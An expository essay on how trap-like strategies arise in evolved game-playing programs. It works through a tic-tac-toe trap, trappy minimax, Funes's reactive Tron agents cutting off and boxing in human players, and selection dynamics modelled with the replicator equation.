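# Emergent strategies in evolved game-playing programs: how traps can arise without any program planning them

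## What a trap is, and what it means that nobody planned it

A computer produces an evolved game-playing program without anyone writing it move by move. It generates many random programs, lets them play, copies the ones with the best results, alters some of the copies and repeats the cycle for many generations. Researchers have evolved players of checkers, backgammon, chess endgames and simulated tank battles in this way. People describe how some of these programs play in terms of human cunning, saying that they set traps, lay bait or conceal what they hold. In the best-documented case, programs that played the video game Tron cut off and boxed in human opponents, although the programs had no memory and could not work out even one move ahead.

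To call such behaviour an unplanned trap is to claim something about both the move and its origin. The claim about the move is easier to state precisely.

### A trap in tic-tac-toe

The squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered here from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. X opens in a corner, square 1. O takes the centre, square 5, the only reply that can force a draw. X takes the opposite corner, square 9. O's mark blocks the diagonal, so neither player threatens to win on the next move, and O is free to take any of the six remaining squares.

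Four of these are edges, and every edge leads to a draw. If O plays 2, for instance, O threatens the column 2-5-8, X has to block at 8, and the two sides keep blocking each other until the board is full. The other two squares are corners, and both lose for O. If O plays 3, threatening the diagonal 3-5-7, X blocks at 7 and now holds three corners with two open lines, 1-4-7 and 7-8-9, and O can block only one of them.

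This is a good trap because the losing reply looks slightly better than the safe one. A player who counts the lines still open to X sees three after O plays the edge and only two after O plays the corner. The count is misleading because X's win comes three moves later.

At the second move, X could instead have taken the neighbouring corner, square 3. That threatens the top row, O blocks at 2, and anyone who keeps completing their own lines and blocking X's will reach a draw. The 9-year-olds whom Siegler and Crowley studied in *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains* played this way. They won when they could and blocked when they had to, but did not yet set up forks (positions with two threats at once). This seems to be a normal stage, since *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) found that children add their rules for the game one at a time. Against such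 a child, X draws by taking square 3 but wins by taking square 9 whenever the child happens to pick a corner.

### Two values of one move

Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Write $v(m,r)$ for the result when a player makes move $m$, the opponent replies $r$, and both sides play correctly afterwards. The move then has two values:

$$W(m) = \min_r v(m,r), \qquad A(m) = \sum_r p(r \mid m)\, v(m,r)$$

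$W$ is the worst-case value, which assumes the opponent makes the best reply. $A$ is the average value, where $p(r \mid m)$ is how often real opponents answer $m$ with $r$. Both of X's options above have a worst-case value of 0. Against a child who takes wins and blocks threats but otherwise picks squares at random, the neighbouring corner also averages 0, while the opposite corner averages $\tfrac{2}{6} \times 1 + \tfrac{4}{6} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The opposite corner's average rises to 1 against a child who always prefers corners and falls to 0 against an adult who knows the trick.

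A trap is a move or position that succeeds because opponents tend to answer it wrongly. Its average value is well above its worst-case value, and above what the safer moves would have achieved against the same opponents. Since $p$ describes the opponents, a move can be a trap against some opponents and useless against others. The definition suits games in which both players see everything, but in poker and other games with hidden information, a deceptive move can succeed even against a perfect opponent.

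Minimax, the standard procedure in computer chess and similar games, uses only $W$ and ignores the frequencies $p$. The program builds a tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on, and scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It then carries the scores back towards the root, taking the highest at each of its own turns and the lowest at each of the opponent's. Squares 3 and 9 both score zero, so the program chooses between them by something like the order in which it lists its moves. If a trap makes the worst case any worse, minimax rejects it. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) pointed out that such programs therefore play the same way against a novice as against an expert. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine, still searches, evaluates and minimaxes, at millions of positions per second.

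In the game of Sim, two players take turns colouring the lines between six points, and whoever completes a triangle in their own colour loses. Every first move loses against perfect play, so $W$ gives minimax no basis for choosing among them. *Graph Ramsey games* suggests that a program moving first should maximise the chance of a human mistake, which amounts to switching from $W$ to $A$.

Real opponents depart from best play in regular ways. In one task in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, subjects needed four correct choices in a row to win. About half of them got the first choice wrong, but almost nobody erred when only one choice was left. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied over 1,000 people and 121 mostly unfamiliar board games. They found that a model looking no more than one step ahead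 generally captured how first-time players chose their moves. A trap therefore works well when it relies on a mistake whose punishment comes several moves later.

The two values also differ among practised players, though less. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined people's online results, adjusted for their ratings, in 1,661 chess openings that Stockfish puts within a tenth of a pawn of equality. The results typically favoured one side by about two percentage points, and the lean measured in one group of accounts predicted the lean in a separate group. The study is an observational preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Park acknowledges that some of the effect may come from who chooses which opening.

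### A trap set on purpose

A programmer who wants traps can add the missing consideration to minimax. *Trappy Minimax* (Gordon and Reda, 2006) does this with scores that ordinary search already produces. Most game programs search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, up to some maximum, because the results of shallow searches speed up the deeper ones. The program therefore has a score for each possible reply at every depth. If a reply looks good for the opponent in the shallow searches but bad in the deepest one, a hasty opponent may choose it.

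The algorithm rates a trap by its "trappiness" and its profit. Trappiness, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the deep score departs from the shallow ones (their median, in one version). With $M$ for the deep score and $U$ for the shallow median, both from the program's side, trappiness climbs from 0 to 0.75 as the gap $M - U$ grows to the size of $M$, and from there to 1 as the gap reaches four times that size. Profit is what the program gains if the opponent takes the tempting reply instead of the correct one. In the worked example, the correct reply leaves the program 6 points ahead. The tempting reply has a shallow median of 6 points in the opponent's favour but leaves the program 12 ahead at full depth. Trappiness is therefore 0.792 and profit is 12 − 6 = 6, and their product, the trap's quality, is 4.75. The program scales this figure down so that it never exceeds a quarter of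 the guaranteed score, then adds it to the value of the move.

Gordon and Reda tested the idea in Othello with a program called Desdemona. In one position, almost exactly like the tic-tac-toe case, two moves each guaranteed an evaluation of 400. Plain minimax played one of them. The trappy version raised its evaluation of the other to 448 and played that, and the weaker opponent chose the wrong reply. The trap gained 100 evaluation points, but the trappy version won the game by 54 discs to 10, a slightly smaller margin than the plain version's 56 to 8.

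The overall results give little evidence that setting traps helps. When both versions searched equally deep, Gordon and Reda counted four wins in six for plain minimax, although the scores they list give three each. When Desdemona searched deeper than its opponent, setting traps improved its disc count in four of six comparisons, two of them by a single disc. Against people on the Yahoo! Games site, the trappy version reached a rating of 1702 after 50 games and the plain version 1680 after another 50. Their records (40 wins, 9 losses and 1 draw against 39, 9 and 2) differ by one game. The outcomes of individual traps are more informative. Of the 198 set for human players, people fell for 61, found the best reply to 34 and chose some other inferior reply to 103. But there is no baseline for how often the same people would have blundered as badly without a trap on the board.

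Planning a trap is hard because it requires predicting the opponent's mistakes. In *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) gave the search an explicit description of how the opponent evaluates positions. Donkers wrote a doctoral thesis on such searches and concluded that their applicability was "clearly less than expected previously". Better data on human play has not removed the difficulty. *Otter* (2026) presents a model that predicts the moves of chess players at each rating level, and reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders because they are rare in the games it learns from. All earlier models of this type have the same fault.

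### How a program evolves

Evolution does not need the forecast. *Evolutionary Games* (Sipper, 2010) describes the procedure, which starts with a representation, a format in which a player can be written down and altered. This may be a list of numbers, such as the connection weights of a neural network, or a small tree-shaped program. The computer creates a population of random players and gives each a score, called its fitness. Fitter players are more likely to become parents, which the computer copies to produce offspring. Variation then alters the offspring through mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of one player, and crossover, which swaps parts between two. The new generation plays its games, and the cycle repeats.

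Sipper's own example is Robocode, a contest between simulated tanks. The evolved part of each player consisted of three formulas, which ran whenever the radar detected an enemy and set how far to drive, how far to turn the tank and how far to turn the gun. The formulas used arithmetic and simple conditions to combine current readings, such as the enemy's distance and the tank's remaining energy. A player's fitness was its average share of the points in battles with three programs from an online league. The best evolved player came third in its first league tournament and later rose to first place, ahead of programs that people had written.

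In coevolution, a program's fitness depends on other players that are also changing, so no human has to supply a strategy to practise against. *Evolutionary Computation and Games* (Lucas and Kendall, 2006) describes the checkers program Blondie24, whose network of 5,046 weights evolved this way by playing other such networks. The only information from each game was whether the program had won or lost.

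This kind of fitness is an average over games against whichever opponents were present, so it samples $A$, whereas minimax computes $W$. A random change that makes a player choose square 9 over square 3 will not raise its fitness among experts, but will raise it considerably among players who cannot see forks. In the second case the change will tend to spread, and no part of the procedure has to contain the idea of a fork for this to happen.

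How much foresight the finished player has is a separate question. A policy is the rule that turns what a program perceives into its next action. A reactive agent's policy depends only on its present inputs, with no memory or look-ahead. Look-ahead means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. The Robocode tanks did not look ahead at all, while Blondie24 chose its moves with a conventional minimax search, often ten moves deep, and used its evolved network only to judge positions. An opponent model is an internal representation of what the opponent is likely to do. Van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck, in *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games*, use the term more widely and allow a model to be implicit in a program's strategy. By their usage even trappy minimax has one, since it is based on the assumption that opponents judge by shallow search.

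### Four places where a plan could sit

Suppose a program plays the opposite corner against a nine-year-old and wins. An onlooker who says it set a trap is right so far, because the move worked through the child's mistake. Whether there was a plan depends on what produced the move, and there are four places to look for one.

One possible planner is the program itself, as it plays. Trappy minimax plans its traps this way. When choosing a move, it computes how tempting the bad reply is and how much it would gain from that reply, and without those two numbers it would not prefer the trap. A reactive agent with the rule "if X has 1 and O has 5, play 9" makes the same move without computing either number.

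Planning could also happen during training. The evolutionary loop does none, since mutation changes programs without predicting the effects and selection compares scores from finished games. Some other methods do look ahead during training, for example when a search picks good moves and a network learns to copy them. Such a network may play without looking ahead and still set traps that came from planning during training.

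A human designer may also have written the opening into the program, perhaps without noticing. In commercial games, van den Herik and colleagues observe, developers shape computer-controlled opponents around a model of the human player that they hold "perhaps unconsciously". With evolved programs, the designer chooses the inputs, the fitness measure and often the opponents, and any of these can favour traps. Designers can also deceive players without the network playing any part. Lucas and Kendall recount that Blondie24's makers picked the name to attract online players who would assume they were facing a blonde 24-year-old woman.

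Finally, an observer may describe a plan that the program doesn't have. A plain minimax program that happens to list square 9 before square 3 will play the trap in every game. Nobody could distinguish it from the trappy program or the reactive one by the game records alone.

An unplanned strategy is a pattern of play that serves a purpose not represented in any program that carries it out. This definition covers only the program playing the game, so anyone who claims that nobody planned a trap must also examine the training process and the designer. The definition excludes the list-order program, because its wins against children have nothing to do with why it plays square 9, whereas an evolved player's rule survived because it won. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for this kind of reason, which explains why a design works although nobody ever had it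 in mind.

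## Reactive Tron players that boxed in human opponents

In September 1997 four computer scientists at Brandeis University, Pablo Funes, Elizabeth Sklar, Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack, put a Tron game on the web where anyone with a browser could play against evolved programs. The programs' results against visitors determined which of them stayed. When the researchers had evolved players without people, the programs often ended up avoiding each other. Funes calls this pattern "live and let live" in *Initial Experiment*, and human visitors were unlikely to follow it.

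Funes, Sklar and colleagues reported on the site's first two months in *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology* (1997). Funes later analysed a much longer record in his doctoral thesis, *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains* (2001). The site eventually collected over 200,000 games, in which more than 4,000 people played against some 3,000 evolved players.

### The game and the agents

Tron comes from a 1982 Disney film in which riders on futuristic motorcycles leave solid walls behind them. In the version that Funes describes in *Tron Light Cycles*, two players start near the middle of a board of 256 by 256 pixels, heading the same way. They move at the same constant speed, turn only at right angles and leave a wall wherever they go. The first to hit a wall loses, no matter who built it. A player who goes off one edge of the screen comes back on the opposite edge.

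A human player sees the whole board, while an agent (one of the evolved programs) gets only eight numbers. Each number measures how close the nearest wall is in one direction (ahead, behind, left, right or along one of the four diagonals). It is 1 if the wall is in the next pixel, falls as the distance grows, and is 0 if there is no wall in that direction. A human's trail and the agent's own trail produce the same readings.

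The evolved part of an agent is a single expression, limited to 512 symbols and seven levels of nesting. It combines the eight readings and some constants between 0 and 1, using arithmetic, an if-then test that compares two quantities, and two commands, turn left and turn right. Every three steps, the agent evaluates the expression on its current readings. It turns if the result is a turn command and otherwise keeps going straight.

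Some of the expressions were short. After the first 82 days the agent with the best record, number 510006, had won 87% of its 63 games, and the researchers could reduce its code to four lines:

1. If the front reading is below 0.92, go straight.
2. Otherwise, if the rear-right reading is 0.92 or less, turn left.
3. Otherwise, if the left reading is lower than the right one, turn right.
4. Otherwise, turn left.

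A reading of 0.92 corresponds to a wall about 20 pixels away, or 8% of the board's width. The third line looks like a mistake, since it turns the agent towards the nearer wall. The researchers also said they found the use of the rear-right sensor confusing. In play, the agent still avoided walls, got out of dead ends and packed its turns tightly when it had little room.

### Two populations

Visitors played only a few hundred games a day, which is very few for an evolutionary algorithm, so the researchers kept two populations. The first had 100 agents that played people, and the server picked one at random for each game. A generation ended when every new agent had played at least 10 games and every surviving agent at least 5. The server then replaced the 10 least fit agents with new ones.

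The newcomers came from a second population of 1,000 agents, which started from random expressions each time and never played a person. These agents played against a training set of 25, the 15 fittest agents from the web and 10 from their own population. They scored more for beating opponents that seldom lost. Each generation, offspring of the better half replaced the worse half. The system ran about one generation and 25,000 games an hour. When the web population was ready for new members, the 10 best agents joined it.

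In this original design, the agents that did well against people had no offspring. They stayed on the site and served as training partners for the next batch, so newcomers had to be able to beat them. Success against people therefore affected breeding only indirectly, which matters for any claim that human mistakes shaped the agents' play.

### The fitness formula

An agent that happened to draw weak opponents would have looked strong if the server had simply counted wins. The formula corrects for this by comparing each person's results against one agent with the same person's results against all of them:

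$$F(a)=\sum_{h}\left(\frac{l(h,a)}{p(h,a)}-\frac{l(h)}{p(h)}\right)\left(1-e^{-p(h)/10}\right)$$

The sum runs over every person $h$ who has played agent $a$. Each person lost $l(h,a)$ of their $p(h,a)$ games against the agent and $l(h)$ of all their $p(h)$ games on the site. The last factor gives little weight to people who have played only a few games.

If a regular visitor has lost 16 of her 40 games, an agent that wins its one game with her scores $(1-0.4)\times 0.98$, or about 0.59, and an agent that loses it scores about −0.39. Against a beginner who has lost 9 of 10 games, a win adds only 0.06 and a loss subtracts 0.57. Someone who plays once and never returns adds nothing, because the two fractions are then equal. Trapping a novice therefore added very little to an agent's score, unless the novice kept playing and proved hard for other agents to beat.

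The thesis version of the formula, which Funes gives in *Fitness Function*, replaces losses with losses minus wins. It also omits the minus sign in the exponent, presumably a misprint, since the weight would be negative without it. For a later part of the experiment, Funes introduced a different measure based on statistical estimates of the players' strength. Both measures use only the results of games and don't reward an agent for cutting anyone off or enclosing territory.

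### Results against people

Funes and colleagues reported that the agents' share of wins had risen from roughly 28% to 35% after 22,494 games. By the end of the first 82 days, after 37,295 games, it had reached about 55%, with an average of 42% over the whole period. The rise was uneven, and during one dip, at around the 8,000th game, most of the games were played by one person with the login name "khith".

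These figures understate how much the agents improved, because people were learning too. Over the 82 days, a person had a 73% chance of losing their first game, but only a 53% chance after ten games. To separate the two kinds of learning, the researchers looked only at the first ten games of everyone who had played at least ten. In those games, the agents' share of wins rose from around 40% to nearly 74%. This comparison is valid only if people who arrived in December were as good at the game as those who had arrived in September.

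The agents kept improving. *Co-evolution, Determinism and Robustness* (Blair, Sklar and Funes, 1998) puts their share of wins at more than 60%, after over 2,500 people had played, one of them 5,028 times. For the thesis, Funes treated all the agents as one player and estimated every player's strength from the record of who had beaten whom. Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning* that this combined player started out worse than 70% of the humans and finished among the best 5%.

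That ranking describes the whole collection of agents. Visitors met a different agent in almost every game, so they had little chance to work out how any one of them played. Funes argues in *Evolution as Mixture of Experts* that people would have adapted quickly if the server had kept sending the same agent. A trick that won once may well have worked because the opponent had never seen it before.

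### A cutoff and a box

The site stored every turn of every game, so Funes could replay them. For the section *Emergent Behaviors* (2001) of his thesis, he selected a few games in which agents did something interesting. Several of these feature agent 5210008, which had played 528 games when Funes examined it and ranked tenth in a sample of agents with at least 100 games each. Its expression was far longer than that of the champion from the early months. *An Advanced Agent* gives its length as 449 symbols and its cyclomatic number, which measures the number of independent routes through a program, as 283.

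In one game the agent and a human were running side by side, with the agent ahead. The agent turned sharply right, across the human's path. Human players do this to each other all the time and call it a cutoff. The player in front swerves and hopes the other reacts too late. Funes, in *The cutoff maneuver*, was surprised to see an agent do it, because the agents "don't know where you are!"

In the other game, the agent built a box with a narrow opening. The box lay across the edge of the screen, so part of it appeared on one side and part on the other. Funes recounts in *Topological games* that the human went in, got out, and later ended up inside again. The second time, the human could not escape and crashed. Funes points out that a box in this position is hard for a person to make out, and that someone inside it may have trouble finding the exit.

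A third game is a simpler example of the same human weakness. The agent had built a wall along the edge of the screen, and the human tried to cross the border and ran into it. Funes says that walls like this let agents exploit people's difficulty in understanding how the edges connect. The agents don't have this difficulty because their sensors don't register edges.

### Why the agent cannot have planned them

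The agents are purely reactive, and each acts only on its eight current readings. An agent does the same thing whenever the readings are the same, even if a human is approaching one time and the nearby wall is an old piece of the agent's own trail another time.

To plan a cutoff, a player has to estimate where the opponent will be in a few steps and who will get there first. To plan the box, the agent would have needed some idea of an enclosed region, of a person entering it and of how hard the exit would be to find. The agent cannot even measure how much room it has left, as Funes observes in *Space Filling*. A longer expression would not help, because an agent with 449 symbols can respond to its eight readings in very complicated ways but cannot determine from them which wall has an opponent at the end of it.

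The agent's trail serves partly as a memory. It stays on the board and affects the agent's later readings, so a rule that looks only at the present can produce a spiral or a box over hundreds of steps. But the trail records only where the agent has been and contains no prediction about the opponent.

### An invented rule that cuts people off

A much simpler rule than that of agent 5210008 is enough to produce a cutoff. The one below is invented for illustration, and all it does is avoid walls:

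1. If the front reading is below 0.92, go straight.
2. Otherwise, turn towards the side with the lower reading, left or right.

Suppose each reading is 1 minus the distance divided by 256, which fits the researchers' interpretation of the 0.92 in the champion's code. The agent and a human are both heading up the screen, and the human is moving in a straight line 10 pixels to the agent's right. A wall crosses the agent's path 20 pixels ahead, and another stands 30 pixels to its left. The agent's front reading has just reached 0.92, so it must turn. Its left reading is 0.88, and its right reading depends on how far the human has got.

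| Position of the human | Right reading | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the agent, or ahead | 0.96 | Turns left | The two move apart |
| 5 pixels behind | 0.12 | Turns right | The human gets past first, and the agent faces a new wall |
| 15 pixels behind | 0.12 | Turns right | The agent crosses in front of the human |

In the last two rows, the right-hand sensor's line passes in front of the human, wraps around the board and reaches the left-hand wall from the far side, 226 pixels away. The right side therefore appears wide open, and the agent turns that way.

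If the agent turns right when the human is 15 pixels behind, it needs 10 steps to reach the human's column. By then the human has also moved 10 steps and is 5 pixels from the wall this creates. Turning left leads the human into a dead end between the agent's trail and their own, while turning right leaves them running alongside the new wall, still behind. The agent turns right because a person who has fallen behind leaves the space beside it empty, though anyone watching would say that it had waited until it was in front and then cut the human off.

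In the middle row, the human is only 5 pixels behind. A player who could calculate the race would see that it was lost and would not turn right, but the rule gives the same command whether the human is 5 or 15 pixels behind. The sensors are unhelpful here because the rear-right one points along a diagonal and meets the human's column 10 pixels back. It detects the human 5 pixels behind, when the cutoff is too late, and misses the human 15 pixels behind, when the cutoff works.

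The real agent may have turned for some other reason. Still, according to the caption to the recorded game, it turned because it was ahead, and the invented rule produces the same picture without any calculation of who is ahead.

Obstacle avoidance could also explain the box. An agent that swerves 20 pixels before reaching a wall will usually fail to close a loop in its own trail, leaving an enclosure with a small opening. In *Combined behaviors*, Funes describes another game in which agent 5210008 cut the arena into small spaces by wandering and avoiding obstacles. With enough games, some of those spaces will lie across the edge of the screen, and some people will wander into them. In *Unforced errors*, Funes shows that even one of the best agents could lose a game by crashing into its own trail.

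Descriptions of play can easily suggest more foresight than these agents had. Blair and colleagues write that agent 540004 darted about in an apparently erratic way "looking for opportunities to confine its opponent". The agent had the same eight sensors as the others and could not look for an opponent. The phrase may still accurately describe how its trails looked on the screen.

### What Funes counted

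Because a few striking games cannot show what the agents usually did, Funes also counted some patterns of movement across the whole record. *Quantitative Analysis of Behaviors* (Funes, 2001) defines twelve of these patterns, most by a simple formula for a sequence of turns, which a computer can search for quickly.

| Pattern | Definition | Frequency over time |
|---|---|---|
| Tight turn | Two turns to the same side within 6 steps | Rose |
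| Zig-zag | Two turns one way, then two the other | Rose |
| Filling zig-zag | A zig-zag made of tight turns | Rose |
| Spiral in and out | Four turns to one side, then four to the other | Rose |
| Edging | Running parallel to a screen edge, within 10 pixels of it | Rose |
| Spiral | Four turns in a row to the same side | Fell |
| Asymmetry | Difference between left and right turns, as a share of all turns | Fell |
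| Staircase | Four turns, alternately left and right | No clear trend |
| Diagonal | A staircase with turns less than 15 steps apart | No clear trend |
| Loop | A long straight run, a quick sidestep and a second pass beside the first | No clear trend |
| Turns | Number of turns | No clear trend |
| Edge crossing | Passing over the edge of the screen | No clear trend |

Most of the patterns that became more common help a player survive in a small space. Tight zig-zags fill an area without wasting much of it. A plain spiral often ends in a crash at the centre, but an agent that spirals in loosely can turn round and leave through the gaps.

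Funes then compared agents of different strength, using those that had played a total of at least 10,000 steps. On average, the stronger agents showed more of the patterns that had risen and less of the two that had fallen. But individual agents varied widely, and for any given pattern he could usually find both good and bad players who used it often, and both good and bad players who hardly used it. Humans also differed from agents on these measures, and *Differences Between Human and Agent Behaviors* describes the differences as significant.

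Cutoffs and boxes are not among the twelve. The formulas use only one player's path and, at most, that player's distance from the edge of the screen, whereas a cutoff depends on where two players are at the same moment. The counts therefore don't show how often agents cut people off, how often it worked, or whether it became more common.

### Whether selection favoured the traps

The agents were built in a way that rules out planning, so none of them planned its cutoff or box, however its games are interpreted. The evolutionary loop did not plan these traps either, and the designers' fitness formulas had no term for them. The designers did choose a board whose edges connect, which confuses people and makes no difference to the sensors, but they did not instruct any agent to exploit this.

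It is much less certain that selection favoured these moves because they caught people. If it did, trapping would be what philosophers call a selected effect, one that explains why a trait was copied and kept. But the moves could also have been side effects of avoiding walls and filling space, which are useful against any opponent. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two recorded games, because Funes chose them for being striking. Agent 5210008 had played 528 games, so even if a box like the one he shows arose by accident only once in 500 games, the agent would have had about a 65% chance of producing at least one.

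It is unclear whether the box was a trap in the sense of a position that opponents tend to answer wrongly, since the example is one person who did so twice in the same game. Funes leaves open the related question of whether some agents had adapted to particular kinds of people, such as novices or aggressive players.

The best evidence for selection concerns edging, or building walls along the edge of the screen. Edging became more common over time, and stronger agents did more of it on average. It may also work especially well against people. Against another agent, a wall near the edge is no better than a wall anywhere else, because the board has no edges for agents. If edging spread because it was useful, it was most likely useful against human players.

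An agent that cannot detect the edge of the screen could still follow it by using its own trail as a guide. Suppose that an agent starts in the middle of an otherwise empty board and goes straight up. The board wraps around, so its front sensor detects the start of its own trail beyond the top edge. After $k$ steps the start of the trail is $256-k$ pixels ahead, and the sensor reads $k/256$. If the agent turns when the reading reaches 0.5, it turns after 128 steps, exactly at the edge of the screen, and then runs along it. Mutation could produce such a threshold by chance, and selection through games against people could preserve it.

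Edging might still have spread as a by-product of an opening that was good for other reasons, so the rising count does not prove that edging itself helped the programs win. Funes does not report how often people crashed into walls near the edge compared with walls elsewhere.

Another experiment offers some support for the idea that selection can produce boxing in. Blair and colleagues evolved neural networks to play Tron with the same eight sensors. They started with one network, the champion, and repeatedly made randomly altered copies of it. Whenever a copy beat the champion, they moved the champion's weights part of the way towards the copy's. No human took part. They then tested saved versions of the networks against agents from the website. Against agent 510006, one network made early mistakes at generation 10,000, was playing defensively by generation 20,000, and had learned to "box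 in" its opponent by generation 40,000. Two programs without any randomness always play the same game against each other, so these results were not flukes, at least for that pairing.

These are only four games, by one network against one opponent, and the selection took place among networks rather than people. Evolution could find boxing in, but it was not the only way to win this game. Another network in the same study, with a shorter training run and larger adjustments after each defeat, developed a fragile defence of slowly expanding spirals.

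The stored games would have allowed a more direct test, which is to define a cutoff by both players' positions and count how often it happened in each generation and how often the other player crashed soon afterwards. The agent's side of a game can also be rerun without the human's trail. If agent 5210008 still turned right at the same step, the human did not influence the turn.

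## How selection builds a trap step by step

Suppose a random change makes a program play a baited move, and enough opponents answer it wrongly for the computer to copy the program. The copy inherits the move but no record of why it won games, because the opponents' mistakes affected only the score, which the computer uses to pick parents and then discards.

A trap could spread this way even among reactive programs like the Tron agents, depending on how the rest of the program plays and how many opponents make the mistake.

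### Credit for whole games

Each side makes dozens of moves in a game of checkers, and the result alone doesn't show which of them mattered. The credit assignment problem is the task of dividing credit for the result among the moves. Evolution avoids this problem because selection scores whole programs rather than single moves.

*Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* describes how Chellapilla and Fogel evolved the checkers program Blondie24 from 15 random networks. In each generation, every network produced one altered copy, and all 30 played about ten games each. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2. The 15 networks with the most points became the next parents. Selection depended only on each network's total, not on which games or moves had earned it. After 840 generations, the best network earned a higher rating than 99.61% of the players on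 a games website. Blondie24 looked ahead as it played, but selection can use the same kind of total for reactive players, which do not.

### Half a trap has to pay

Because selection scores the whole program, the value of a baited move depends on the moves that follow it. In the tic-tac-toe trap, X holds squares 1 and 9, and O holds the centre and mistakenly plays 3, threatening the diagonal 3-5-7. A program that already blocks threats and completes its own lines will win from here, because its block at 7 happens to create a fork and its next move completes a line. A single mutation that makes such a program play 9 instead of 3 on its second turn is therefore enough to produce the whole trap.

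A program that doesn't yet block threats gains nothing from the same mutation, since O plays 3 and then wins at 7. Selection can't keep the baited move in reserve until blocking evolves, because it favors only what helps now. Blocking and completing lines help against almost any opponent, so they can spread first, and square 9 becomes worth playing once they have.

A trap that needs two changes can appear much sooner if one of them is useful by itself. Suppose each change turns up in one offspring in 1,000, and each generation has 100 offspring. Either change alone appears about once in 10 generations, but both appear in the same offspring about once in 10,000 generations. If one is useful by itself and spreads through the population, the wait for the other is again about 10 generations.

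Half-formed strategies can succeed because their opponents are often half-formed too. Reynolds, in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, evolved programs that steered simulated vehicles, one chasing and the other fleeing. A program's fitness was the share of time it spent not being "it", averaged over 24 short games against six randomly chosen members of the population. In a run where both vehicles moved at the same speed, some early programs never turned. This was a good way to flee if the pursuer started behind, and Reynolds estimates that it worked between a quarter and half of the time, so these programs multiplied. Some early pursuers crept erratically towards their targets, but they survived because so many of the fleeing vehicles wandered aimlessly.

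Later a better way of fleeing appeared, based on a formula that set the vehicle's turn to the pursuer's distance ahead, or to zero if the pursuer was behind. With the pursuer behind it, the vehicle kept going straight. If the pursuer was in front, the vehicle made turns that were in effect random until it faced the other way. This strategy keeps the useful part of never turning and adds a way to escape when that failed.

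None of this behaviour is a trap, and Reynolds did not trace which programs descended from which. But the experiment shows that a strategy can spread even if it beats only incompetent opponents. Reynolds describes a pursuer from another run that could never have caught a good evader but was well suited to "mowing down incompetent evaders".

### Useless moves that spread with useful ones

Copying a whole program also copies its useless parts. If a baited move gains 0.3 points per game and the program that first plays it also makes a pointless detour that loses 0.1, the program still scores 0.2 points more than its rivals, and the detour spreads with the bait, which biologists call hitchhiking. A later mutation or crossover may separate the two, and selection will then favour the version without the detour. If the detour doesn't change the score, selection has no effect on it.

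In Reynolds's equal-speed run, many evaders flipped about at random while the pursuer was far away and fled efficiently once it came close. The simulation had no energy to save, although this behavior could easily have passed for a clever strategy to save it. Reynolds suggests that the evaders' formulas produced efficient flight only when the pursuer's coordinates were small. The evaders' movements at greater distances did not affect the result, so selection did not correct them.

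A researcher can check whether a striking pattern caused a program's success by removing the pattern and replaying the games. This is easy for a single rule but hard for a formula of several hundred symbols.

### A game with one trap

A small invented game shows when selection favours a trap. The player either sets the trap or plays soundly, and the opponent is either naive or careful. The table gives the player's average result in points, and the opponent loses whatever the player gains.

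| | Naive opponent | Careful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | +1 | −0.5 |
| Sound play | +0.2 | +0.3 |

A careful opponent avoids the bait and punishes the player for offering it. But it loses 0.3 points against sound play, compared with 0.2 for a naive opponent, perhaps because it also turns down safe offers. Each opponent is either naive or careful in all its games and cannot switch when it sees a trap.

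Minimax chooses sound play, which earns at least 0.2, while the trap can lose 0.5. Selection compares averages instead. If a share $x$ of the opponents are naive, the averages are

$$\text{trap: } x - 0.5(1-x) = 1.5x - 0.5, \qquad \text{sound play: } 0.2x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.3 - 0.1x$$

The trap's advantage over sound play is $1.6x - 0.8$, where $x$ is the fraction of opponents who are naive, so it is positive only when more than half of them are. With 60% naive, the trap averages 0.40 and sound play 0.24. With 40% naive, the trap still averages 0.10, but sound play averages 0.26, so the trap becomes less common and can die out despite its positive average score.

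These are long-run averages, and a program may play only a few games before selection acts. If 60% of the opponents are naive, a program that sets the trap in ten games has about one chance in six of scoring less than the average for sound play. If 40% are naive, it has the same chance of scoring more than that average. So selection will sometimes discard a good trap and copy a bad one. Reynolds worried that "mediocre-but-lucky" programs would take over the population, and therefore made half of all removals random. Even a program with a high score could then be removed, and a strategy lasted only if its programs kept being copied.

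### When the opponents evolve too

So far the share of naive opponents has been fixed. In coevolution, the trap reduces that share because naive opponents score poorly against it, and the trap becomes less successful as they become rarer. The replicator equation is the standard tool for tracking both sides. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) explains that the equation assumes a very large population whose members meet at random. Each type's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the average payoff of its population.

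Let $y$ be the share of players that set the trap, and write $T$ and $S$ for the average payoffs of trap and sound play. The players' overall average is $yT + (1-y)S$, so the trap exceeds it by $(1-y)(T-S)$. Multiplying this growth rate by the trap's present share gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(1.6x - 0.8)$$

The opponents' equation follows in the same way. A naive opponent loses 1 point to a trap and 0.2 to sound play, so its average payoff is $-y - 0.2(1-y) = -0.2 - 0.8y$. A careful opponent's average is $0.5y - 0.3(1-y) = -0.3 + 0.8y$. Being naive is therefore better by $0.1 - 1.6y$, and

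$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(0.1 - 1.6y)$$

Both shares stay constant when $1.6x = 0.8$ and $1.6y = 0.1$, so $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $y = \tfrac{1}{16}$. At this rest point, half of the opponents are naive, but only one player in 16 sets the trap.

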